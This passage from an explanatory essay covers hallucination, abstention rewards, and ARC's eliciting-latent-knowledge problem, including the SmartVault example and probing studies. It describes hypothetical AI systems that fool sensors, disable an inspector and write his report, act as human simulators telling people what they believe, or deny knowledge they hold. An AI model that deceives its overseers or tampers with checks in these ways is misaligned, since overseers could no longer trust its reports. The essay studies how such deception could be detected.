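With 22 questions, this is better evidence about the kinds of error that occur than about how common they are. It does expose day-to-day changes in individual answers, which a large benchmark can hide. When Jackson and colleagues ran their test ten times on a sample of models, each model's overall score barely moved. Individual answers could still have changed, because changes can cancel out across thousands of questions, but a person who asks once gets only that day's answer. Outdated policies are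 also difficult for retrieval to handle, since the page may have been accurate when it was written.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

If tests that give no credit for abstaining encourage guessing, developers can change what they reward in training. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, gave small models 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and an adjustable reward r for "I don't know". As with a penalty for wrong answers on a test, the best choice depends on the model's chance of being right, q. Answering pays only if

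q > (1 + r)/2.

Raising r therefore raises the confidence a model needs before an answer is worthwhile. Jha and colleagues trained Qwen-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on about 8,000 examples, then tested it on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option.

| Reward r | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
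| Before training | – | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

The model responded to the reward much as the formula predicts. At r = −0.5, even a blind guess among four options is as good as abstaining, and the model never abstained. At r = 0.3, wrong and right answers both fell by 17 percentage points compared with the untrained model. Whether that is an improvement depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a wrong answer loses one point, the score per hundred questions stays at about 38. If it loses three, the score rises from about −17 to 17. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

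A weaker model, Granite-3.3-2B, changed more drastically, replying "I don't know" to every question at r = 0.3. Before training, it was wrong slightly more often than right, so answering every question gave a negative average reward, while abstaining gave 0.3 each time. To average more than 0.3, a model has to identify questions it is more than 65% likely to answer correctly.

The method also needs a model that sometimes abstains before training. The training algorithm has the model write eight answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so it can't reinforce abstention if none of the eight answers abstains. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before this training and never after it.

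Jha and colleagues got around this by first fine-tuning the model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the correct answers. After further training with rewards, the model abstained on 39% of the problems. Its wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, and its right answers fell from 46% to 35%. Random labels can teach a model that it may abstain, but not which problems to abstain on. Surprisingly, the model did worse, with 21% right and 34% wrong, when they used "I don't know" only for problems the original model had got wrong. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the large share of such examples, around 60%, from which the model never recovered.

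How many right answers a model loses by abstaining depends on how well its confidence separates them from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.71, at the low end of the range they found in published work. To bring its errors down to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. The loss would be about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and negligible only at 0.95 or above. The researchers would rather have models give uncertain answers with a suitable hedge, so that the right ones remain available.

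A model's sense of its own uncertainty also helps with retrieval. A model with web search has to decide when to search, and whether to trust a page or its own memory when they conflict. If it can't judge how reliable its memory is, it will make unnecessary searches and skip ones it needs.

### Knowing more, or knowing what one knows

A model can give fewer wrong answers because it has learned more facts, or because it has become better at recognising which facts it knows. Yona and colleagues argue that most of the progress on factual questions has come from learning more facts. This claim can be checked for two companies using results on the original version of AA-Omniscience. The results come from Jackson and colleagues, from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and other pages by the same firm, and, for Gemini 3 Pro, from the news report *Independent AI testing authority turns from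 saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The figures for wrong answers and any index marked "about" are calculated from the formulas.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | about 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | 19% | 43 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 40% | 13 |
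| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 23% | about 33 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | 8% | 42 |

OpenAI's models fit the argument fairly well. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 18 points and the hallucination rate got slightly worse, so knowledge accounts for the whole gain in the index. GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures. If its hallucination rate had stayed at GPT-5's 81%, its higher accuracy alone would have raised the index to about 33, achieving four-fifths of the total gain since GPT-5. Knowledge's share falls to about two-thirds if the change in hallucination rate is counted first.

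Google's models are an exception. From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon, the index rose by 29 points while accuracy fell by 4, so the whole gain came from fewer wrong answers.

Caution alone probably doesn't explain that. A model that abstained more often at random would also have a lower hallucination rate, but it would lose right answers too. Gemini 3 Pro gave about 54 right answers for every 40 wrong ones, so if its successor had dropped 17 wrong answers per hundred questions at random, it would also have lost about 23 right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost none. It may have learned enough new facts to make up for some losses, but 23 points' worth seems unlikely, given that its accuracy barely changed. Argon gave 15 fewer wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones, which is still much better than random.

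The evidence suggests that most of OpenAI's progress came from greater knowledge, and Google's from better abstention. Yona and colleagues also conjecture that models may never perfectly separate their right answers from their wrong ones. Google's results are consistent with this, since Argon still answers only half the questions correctly and gets some wrong. But they suggest developers had more room to improve abstention than earlier results implied.

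### Somebody has to know the answer

All of these methods need a right answer from outside the model. Retrieval works when somebody has published the fact. A faithfulness check needs a document to compare with the output, and AA-Omniscience needs a reference answer for each question. Jha and colleagues need an answer key to determine which answers earn 1 point and which earn −1 during training.

This is not much of an obstacle for medical exam questions, but it becomes one when nobody can check the answer or when the people who write the answer key are mistaken. Suppose the key for the lighthouse question comes from the tourist leaflet, and r is 0.3. A model that knows the true year loses a point for giving it, earns 0.3 for claiming not to know, and earns the full point for giving the false date of 1817.

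## What is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge?

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers the case where a model knows something that nobody writing an answer key could find out. Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), published it that December. The report goes through a series of ways to train a model to say what it knows, and describes how each could fail.

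### A diamond in a vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. The diamond is in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that is too complicated for its owner to operate by hand, so she trains a model called the predictor. Given camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, it predicts the footage that would follow. People rate predicted videos by whether the diamond looks safe. A search program then tries many action sequences on the predictor and carries out the one with the best rating.

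Many of these sequences are too intricate for anyone to follow, but the ratings depend mostly on the video. Suppose one plan lets a robber take the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond on its pedestal. That plan gets an excellent rating. This can happen even if nobody designed the system to deceive people, because the search keeps whichever plan is rated highest.

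The predictor can forecast that footage correctly only if its computation takes the screen into account. If the screen were going to tear an hour later, a good predictor would forecast that too. So the information the owner needs is somewhere inside the model, even though it isn't in the video. Christiano and colleagues want her to be able to ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an answer based on that information.

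### Would more cameras help?

She could install more cameras or send someone to look. Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are sensible, but give two reasons not to rely on them. First, sensors may stop working as a safeguard once plans become sophisticated enough, and nobody can know in advance when that will happen. In the worst case, the system incapacitates the human inspector and writes the inspection report itself. Second, it is dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system, because a powerful system would constantly be searching for plans that fool the sensors.

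Adding sensors to the vault resembles adding retrieval to a chatbot. Both bring in outside evidence, which can be wrong, and in both cases a second independent source makes errors easier to catch. But retrieval gives a fact to a model that lacks it, whereas in the vault the model has the fact and the owner doesn't. A new camera lets her check the vault without relying on the model, but it doesn't make the model more likely to report the fact.

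The sources of error differ too. Whoever misprinted the lighthouse's date as 1817 wasn't trying to get past a fact-checker, so a second leaflet would probably have the right year. The vault's search rates plans by how they look on the sensors, so it will choose a plan that fools all five cameras if that plan rates higher than guarding the diamond. Michael Winer makes a similar distinction in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). He argues that training has heavily optimised a model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised nature that way.

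*ARC's research agenda* (2026), a critique by a mathematician whom ARC had turned down for a research programme, points out that models now write some of the text that other models retrieve. An agent that can edit the pages someone will later use to check its work is in a similar position to the SmartVault. The success of retrieval on ordinary questions about published facts is only weak evidence that sensors would keep working against a system that plans around them.

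### Two reporters

Christiano and colleagues add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, rather than adding sensors. It shares the predictor's computation of what is going on, but answers questions in words instead of producing a video. The owner can train it on simple scenes where people are sure what happened, including clumsy attempts at tampering, but not on elaborate break-ins, because nobody could label them reliably. She has to hope that its answers stay honest on harder scenes.

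"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" examines what the reporter might learn instead by supposing that the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows. Each arrow means that one variable depends on another, and each dependence has probabilities attached. If the values of some variables are known, one can calculate the probabilities of the others' values. The predictor starts from the opening footage and the actions, and infers everything else, including the later footage. A person starts from the actions and both pieces of footage, and infers what happened.

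Suppose the owner thinks there is a 99% chance that the diamond stays put, a 0.9% chance of a theft that shows on camera, and a 0.1% chance of a theft hidden by a perfect fake image. If the later footage shows the diamond, she can rule out a visible theft, and the probability that the diamond is safe becomes 0.99/(0.99 + 0.001), or about 99.9%. The action sequence contains evidence that the diamond was stolen, but she can't interpret it. The predictor can, and its net places the diamond in a robber's bag.

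The two nets also use different variables. The owner's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A direct translator looks through those points for the diamond, sets the owner's variable to match, and answers from the owner's net. A human simulator takes only the actions and footage from the predictor, runs them through the owner's net, and gives the answer a person would reach.

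Here is how each answers "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?":

| | Diamond safe | Visible theft | Theft behind a fake screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the predictor places the diamond | Pedestal | Robber's bag | Robber's bag |
| What the footage shows | Diamond | Empty pedestal | Diamond |
| What a person concludes | Safe | Stolen | Safe |
| Direct translator | Yes | No | No |
| Human simulator | Yes | No | Yes |

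The training data contain only scenes like the first two. Both reporters give the same answers on these scenes, so their training scores are identical, and adding more scenes of the same kind would not change that. Their answers differ only when the footage fools people, which is when the owner most needs an honest answer. If the search then uses a human simulator's answers to choose plans, it will again favour plans that fool her.

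### One wrong label

If the people labelling 10,000 scenes are fooled once and mark a stolen diamond as safe, the direct translator gives the true answer and loses a point, while the human simulator makes the same mistake as the labellers and gets a perfect score. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) makes the same argument about a chatbot. After one wrong label, "tell the truth" no longer fits the training data, but "tell the questioner what the questioner believes" still does.

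How much this matters depends on whether anything else favours the translator. Let k of N labels be wrong, with a loss of 1 for each mismatch. The translator's average loss is k/N and the simulator's is zero. If training also charges λ for each unit of a reporter's complexity C, the translator wins when

λ(C_simulator − C_translator) > k/N.

With one error in 10,000, the right-hand side is only 0.0001, so a small advantage in simplicity would be enough. Without that advantage, a single error determines the outcome.

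Christiano and colleagues don't regard labelling errors as the main obstacle. To deal with them, they suggest penalising an answer only when a person finds it unambiguously worse than an alternative, and training a second AI to point out how the labeller might be wrong. Developers could also find and recheck the few examples that most influence whether the reporter becomes a simulator. But these measures all rely on the assumption that training with perfect labels would produce the translator, which Christiano and colleagues couldn't establish.

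### The builder and the breaker

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" tests training strategies through a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a strategy. The breaker then describes a way the world might be, including how the predictor and the humans reason, and a bad reporter that would do as well in training as a good one. The breaker's story doesn't have to be likely, but the strategy fails if the builder can't show that the story is implausible.

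The failure must be clear-cut, meaning that the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. If a fake has replaced the diamond, and the predictor uses that fact to forecast the footage correctly, but its reporter answers that the diamond never moved, all three conditions are met. They are not met if a robber swaps the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years, because the right answer isn't obvious. Considering only clear-cut failures lets Christiano and colleagues make progress without a definition of knowledge, which they say they don't have.

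After plain training on easy scenes, the builder's first idea is to get better labels. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and labels the scenes herself. Suppose there are a hundred software flaws that someone might think of exploiting. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and uses 9. An observer checks 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the scene wrong, while a direct translator gets it right.

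The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more careful human who checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter catches everything the operator can devise, so in training it does as well as the translator. But it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands, such as a quirk of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory.

AI assistants could teach people that physics. The breaker answers that learning to explain something may take far more compute than learning to predict it. Training a network to predict how proteins fold, as AlphaFold does, may take much less compute than training one that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. ARC wants a solution that adds only a little to the cost of training the original system, because developers will be tempted to skip a more expensive one. Within that limit, the predictor could still contain knowledge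 that its owner lacks.

The builder's last proposal of this kind is to search directly for the changes to the human Bayes net that would make people's predictions most accurate, then have people adopt them. Christiano and colleagues call this imitative generalization. It might give people all of the predictor's knowledge, but the best net for predicting footage may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so people using it could predict the footage accurately without knowing how to label the scene.

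### Matching two pictures of the world

Ontology identification is the problem of working out which parts of such a net correspond to familiar things. An ontology here is the set of things that a model of the world contains. In *ARC's first technical report* (2021), the Alignment Research Center describes the core difficulty as learning this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

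Christiano and colleagues compare the problem to receiving the source code of a simulation that contains our whole universe. Everything we care about is somewhere in the simulation, and the right correspondence between the code and those things might be obvious once someone found it. But they would still need a way to find it and to distinguish it from a false one that only gives plausible answers.

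The usual example of a mismatch between a model's categories and ours is a model that describes the world in terms of atoms while people think about solid objects. The researchers found this example useful but didn't expect a real mismatch to be so simple. They worried more about a model whose internal categories are neither finer nor coarser than ours, and may not look like categories to us at all. They weren't sure how much of the remaining problem this mismatch made up, and said it could be 50% or 5%. Other difficulties include a predictor that trains further models inside itself, each with its own latent knowledge.

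### Penalising the wrong reporter

If better data can't distinguish the reporters, a developer might penalise the simulator for how it works, most obviously for its complexity. A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a dictionary from one net to the other.

But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor gets bigger, and the model of human reasoning doesn't. Christiano and colleagues give an example from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. People in this world see only the number of live cells in large squares, and think in terms of objects that move or flicker. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the objects' size. A simulator stores how the objects appear to behave, which takes relatively less space as they grow. With large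 enough objects, the simulator can be the simpler reporter.

A penalty on computing time seems more promising, because the simulator has to reason through the human net for every question, while the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. But the reasoning in the training scenes might take the simulator little computation. Making the scenes harder helps only if the translator can solve them and the simulator can't, and an encrypted message, for example, would defeat both. Christiano and colleagues left open the possibility that some clever set of scenes would give the translator a lasting advantage.

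Another proposal uses the order in which the predictor computes things. It computes the predicted footage last, so a reporter that waits for the footage is suspect, and a developer could penalise reporters for relying on late steps. But suppose a robber first rigs the camera to show a diamond forever, and will steal the diamond only if he can do so unseen. Once he rigs the camera, it is certain that no human will believe a theft took place, even though the theft itself is still undecided. A reporter that answers "safe" at the first proof that either the diamond is safe or people will think so will answer early, and will be wrong if he steals it.

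Another way to tell a direct translator from a human simulator is to connect each to a different predictor. The direct translator should then produce nonsense, while the human simulator, which needs only the footage, will carry on as before. Astral Codex Ten compares this to playing a Klingon recording to a Chinese translator suspected of making things up. If he "translates" it just as fluently, he is a fraud. The breaker replies that a fraud could first check that the recording is in Chinese. Likewise, a simulator could spot-check the predictor and produce nonsense whenever it isn't the expected one. This is easy if the predictor has a short description, as it might if it were built from simple laws of physics.

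Finally, the developer can compare answers across scenes. If the fake screen is present in two nearly identical scenes but its edge is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that one is exposed as a simulator. To pass such checks, a simulator would have to give consistent answers across scenes it hasn't seen, which might be harder than answering truthfully.

Christiano and colleagues suspect that a consistent false story always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would be enough to establish the truth. They also think a simulator might find one with little computation, because the checks depend mostly on how humans reason and not on the predictor's size. They say this argument is far from conclusive. It is the weakest of the breaker's replies, and researchers soon tried the idea it was meant to rule out, using consistency checks, on real models.

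### Is the worst case the right one?

Astral Codex Ten warns that many of these replies will strike readers as speculative, nitpicky or bizarre, and says ARC admits this. Real networks are not Bayes nets. A counterexample shows that a strategy could fail, but a developer also wants to know whether it will. People who expect the problem to be easy in practice can hope that a reporter trained on easy questions will answer hard ones truthfully too. Others expect to avoid the hard version by using weaker AI systems whose work humans can still check to solve the rest.

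ARC responds to the objection that a predictor using a Bayes net is unrealistic by arguing that an honest reporter has no obvious reason to fail just because the predictor uses one, so a strategy that fails there is suspect. The researchers see no reason why a messier network would be easier. They fear that if they wait to see what happens, a method that works on human-level AI could break soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. They can also reject many strategies on paper in the time it would take to test one.

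These are good reasons for someone to work on the worst case, but only experiments can show how often training a real network produces a simulator. The Alignment Research Center also concedes on its website that its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models.

### A test for consistency

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) made the first well-known attempt a year later in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They looked for truth inside language models without using labels, which would avoid the problem of human error. They reasoned that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and that few other things a model represents would follow the same rule.

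Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts with yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?". It makes two versions of each, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and records the model's activations for both. It then subtracts the average activations for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the final word itself doesn't stand out. A linear probe turns each result into a probability that the statement is true. Call these p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise, on average,

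[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could minimize that term alone by outputting 0.5 for every input, so the second term rewards confidence.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Inconsistency | Lack of confidence | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

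The probe's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the third row. The loss does not determine whether a high number means "true" or "false", so Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and kept the better result.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one option. An ordinary probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. (They tested a sixth model but left it out of the averages because it had trained on most of the datasets.)

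A more relevant test used prompts that began with a series of wrong answers, to encourage the model to keep answering wrongly. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. In that one model, the activations still contained the right answers when the output was less reliable. The result attracted other researchers, including the group behind EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project that built on CCS.

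### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the reasoning behind CCS doesn't hold, because a consistent probe can track any yes-or-no property of a question. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. The two values always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, even though the outputs don't depend on the correct answer.

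The proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe may not be able to count letters, and training may not find one that does. So Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see what CCS finds in practice. They took film reviews, asked whether each was positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of them instead identified the random word 100% of the time.

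In a more realistic version, the prompt described an expert called Alice whose answers everyone copies, and stated her randomly assigned opinion of each review. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion, and sometimes did so even when the prompt described only her general outlook. Almost half the CCS probes predicted her view on the questions her outlook affected. The effect was weaker in a model with additional training to follow instructions, and was equally clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically.

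Alice's opinion is a small-scale version of what the human simulator reports. It is information about what somebody believes, has the same logical structure as truth, and can be more prominent in the activations than the truth is. Farquhar and colleagues expect that more sophisticated methods will also have trouble telling a model's knowledge from that of a character it represents. They also found that much simpler methods, which look for the largest difference among the activations, gave similar results to CCS, which suggests that the consistency rule contributed little to CCS's results.

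*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to fix the method by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately, so that distractions such as a random word would matter less. This doesn't distinguish Alice's beliefs from the model's.

### Models with known secrets

Another approach was to build models whose hidden knowledge researchers already knew. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, used 12 datasets to fine-tune models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. Their best probe, trained with labels on contrasting pairs of answers, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if a model's answers scored 0.95 without "Bob" in the prompt and 0.45 with it, the probe would score about 0.90.

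On questions harder than those used to train it, the probe recovered 75%. This is encouraging for the simplest strategy in the 2021 report, which is to train on easy questions and hope the training carries over to harder ones. A separate detector, which looked for unusual internal activity, flagged the untruthful answers with an AUROC of 0.95. But unlike the vault's owner, the researchers had taught the models a crude rule for when to be wrong and knew the right answers to the hard questions.

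Since then, researchers have planted more elaborate secrets in models and tried more ways to uncover them. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Both questioning the model and examining its internals revealed the word.

In a follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), some of the same researchers trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One gave replies that fitted a female user, but claimed not to know the user's gender when asked. The most effective techniques were to write the start of the model's reply and let the model continue, which requires no access to activations. This makes these models easier to audit, but it is unclear whether the techniques would work as well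 on a model that hides its knowledge more robustly.

Other researchers train a second model to answer questions about the first one's activations, so it effectively serves as a reporter. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains an alternate persona within the same model, with access to the same internal states. *MechELK* (2026) locates the parts of a model that seem to carry knowledge, tests whether they affect its answers, and then amplifies them. It identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's output was wrong or evasive.

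By 2026, there was good evidence that a model's activations can contain right answers that the model doesn't give, and researchers had several ways to extract them when someone could check the result. Researchers studying lie detection have since run harder tests on similar tools. None of these experiments shows that a reporter would stay honest on questions where nobody can check, because the researchers needed the true answer to know whether their method had worked.

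### Where ARC stands now

ARC has not solved the problem, and no longer works on it mainly by looking for a way to train reporters. In 2021 its researchers were optimistic that within a year they would either make significant progress or understand why the problem was hard. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists. ARC then offered prizes for new proposals. LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a forum page collecting dozens of replies and follow-ups, still described it as an open problem in 2025.

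ARC's website still refers readers to the 2021 report for its broader goals, but ARC now works on explaining neural networks mathematically. It aims to estimate how a network will behave from its weights, without assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. That assumption fails for a human simulator, which looks honest in every scene that people can check. One result so far is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of network with random weights more efficiently than running the network on random inputs would.

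The idea most closely linked to the vault is mechanistic anomaly detection. If researchers understood why the footage normally shows a diamond, namely that one is in front of the camera, they could flag cases where it shows one for a different reason. Winer writes that this idea has mostly been set aside for now, and that nobody has yet turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture.

David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, set out his doubts about ARC's plan in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). One concerns facts that have no deeper explanation, such as that "Barack" is usually followed by "Obama". A program that searches for explanations has to decide which facts to accept without one, and if it accepts too many, it could miss the deception it was meant to catch. A reply from ARC's side compares this to training a network. Someone could have objected that a network has no way to determine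 which facts to memorise and which to compress into a theory, yet networks do learn. The comparison makes the plan look less hopeless, but it doesn't provide a method for deciding which facts to accept. According to *ARC's research agenda*, Matolcsi puts the chance that the full plan works close to zero.

Christiano, who has returned to ARC as executive director, is a little more hopeful. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and presents ARC's work as the best single backup plan. He gives the work about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. If it is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

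## Do language models know more than they say?

Sometimes a model's ordinary reply is wrong, but the right answer turns up in its activations or under an unusual prompt. A model that gives 1817 instead of 1871 for the Port Ansel lighthouse may never have learned the year, or may have learned it but fail to recall it when asked. It may also be able to recall the year but give a different answer because its training or instructions discourage the truth. More training data would help only with missing facts, while a better prompt or more time to think might fix failed recall. People who worry about deception care mostly about withheld answers, but a probe that finds 1871 in the activations can't by itself show whether the model is withholding the year or failing to use it.

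### Disagreement without deceit

Burns and colleagues found that probes were slightly more accurate than models' own answers, and some researchers compared this to lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested that interpretation on two small models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, by comparing the probability each model gave to an answer with the probability from a linear probe. When the model is confidently wrong, they call the disagreement "deception" if the probe is confidently right and confabulation if the probe is unsure, though they don't claim that "deception" involves any intent. They also looked for heterogeneity, where the probe does better on some questions and the model on others.

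In most disagreements, either the probe or the model was unsure. Of the three question sets, only CREAK, a collection of crowdsourced claims, produced many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many mistakes on it. GPT-J's answers to CREAK were right 50.4% of the time, about the same as guessing, so the model may just have handled the prompt badly. Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt probably existed.

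The probes also had an advantage, because they were trained on labelled examples from each set while the models answered without such training. After fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs, GPT2-XL beat its probe by 6.9 percentage points on science questions and by 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on the third set. So a probe can be more accurate than a model's answers without having detected knowledge that the answers leave out. Later researchers tried to establish more directly whether a model contained a particular fact.

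### Getting a known fact wrong

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) classifies hallucinations by whether the model knows the right answer and how certain it is of the wrong one.

| | Certain of the wrong answer | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Doesn't know it | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

To find out what a model knows, the researchers ask it each question six times, after showing it three other questions with answers. For one reply the model picks the most likely token at each step, and for the other five it picks with some randomness. They count the model as knowing the answer if all six replies match the expected one, and as not knowing it if none do. Llama-3.1-8B got all six right for 66.0% of TriviaQA questions and none right for 30.6%. The researchers set aside the few in between.

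They then asked the model the known questions again with different prompts. Some prompts asked for truthful answers, and others imitated users with particular personalities. One of the imitations, full of typos, described a weak student who only needs to pass a test. When a prompt told Llama to be truthful and accurate, it changed its answer for the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Three models, tested on two sets of questions with all the kinds of prompt, got between 3.7% and 13.9% of the known questions wrong.

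By this test, a small share of all errors concern facts the model knows. With the most natural prompts, Llama missed 5.2% of the TriviaQA answers it knew. Those misses made up about 3.4% of all the questions, and it didn't know the answers to another 30.6%, so roughly one error in ten concerned a known fact. The same calculation gives about one in twenty on Natural Questions, a harder set.

The calculation assumes that six failures mean ignorance. To check their classification, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which means changing a model's activations while it writes. They averaged the activations behind wrong answers (H) and those behind right ones (F), then shifted each new activation E in the direction of the right ones:

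E′ = E + α(F − H),

where α sets the strength of the push. Steering adds no facts, so it should help only if the model already has them. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13 to 21% of the errors on known facts and 5 to 7% of the errors on unknown ones.

This is decent evidence that the two groups of errors differ, but they may differ in more than knowledge. A model that has just given the right answer six times may need only a little steering to give it again. Steering also failed on about four-fifths of the known facts. The few successes on "unknown" facts could be lucky guesses, or the model may have known those facts and the six-answer test missed it.

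A model can also be certain of a wrong answer when it knows the right one. The researchers measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token, and chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Depending on the model and the measure, 9 to 43% of the errors on known facts had a certainty above that threshold.

Simhi and colleagues describe errors on known facts as "dishonest", which seems too strong. A request for accuracy gives a model no reason to name the wrong animal. The three models also made errors mostly on different questions, even among those they all knew, which looks more like unreliable recall than a policy of hiding something.

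### Recognising an answer the model can't produce

A model can fail many more than six times and still recognise the right answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they pair every right answer with every plausible wrong one and compute

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

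An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as how likely the model is to write the answer, or to label it correct when shown it. An internal score can also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score does.

In one example, the researchers asked Gemma-2-9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Two of the six candidate answers were right ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, so there were 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

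| Score | Highest-ranked answer | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | BMW | 3/8 |
| Probability of labelling it correct | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5/8 |
| Linear probe on the activations | Volvo Buses | 8/8 |

They did the same for roughly 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels, sampling a thousand answers to each from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These percentages are relative differences in K, not the share of its knowledge that a model doesn't express. If the best external score were 0.50, a 40% gap would put the probe at 0.70.

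For 56% of the questions, all of the sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the list, and for 9% of the questions the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model had not produced it in a thousand attempts. People similarly recognise names they couldn't recall. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to only 23.7% when the list held just the model's own samples, and to 32.0% when the researchers added the right answer.

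The ranking test addresses part of the problem that Liu and colleagues raised. A probe that detects only uncertainty can separate hard questions from easy ones, but ranking several answers to the same question requires information about each answer.

Larger models seem to encode most well-documented facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it after reading the text that leads up to it in the original article. They count it as known only if the model can answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, the model should be able to say both where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

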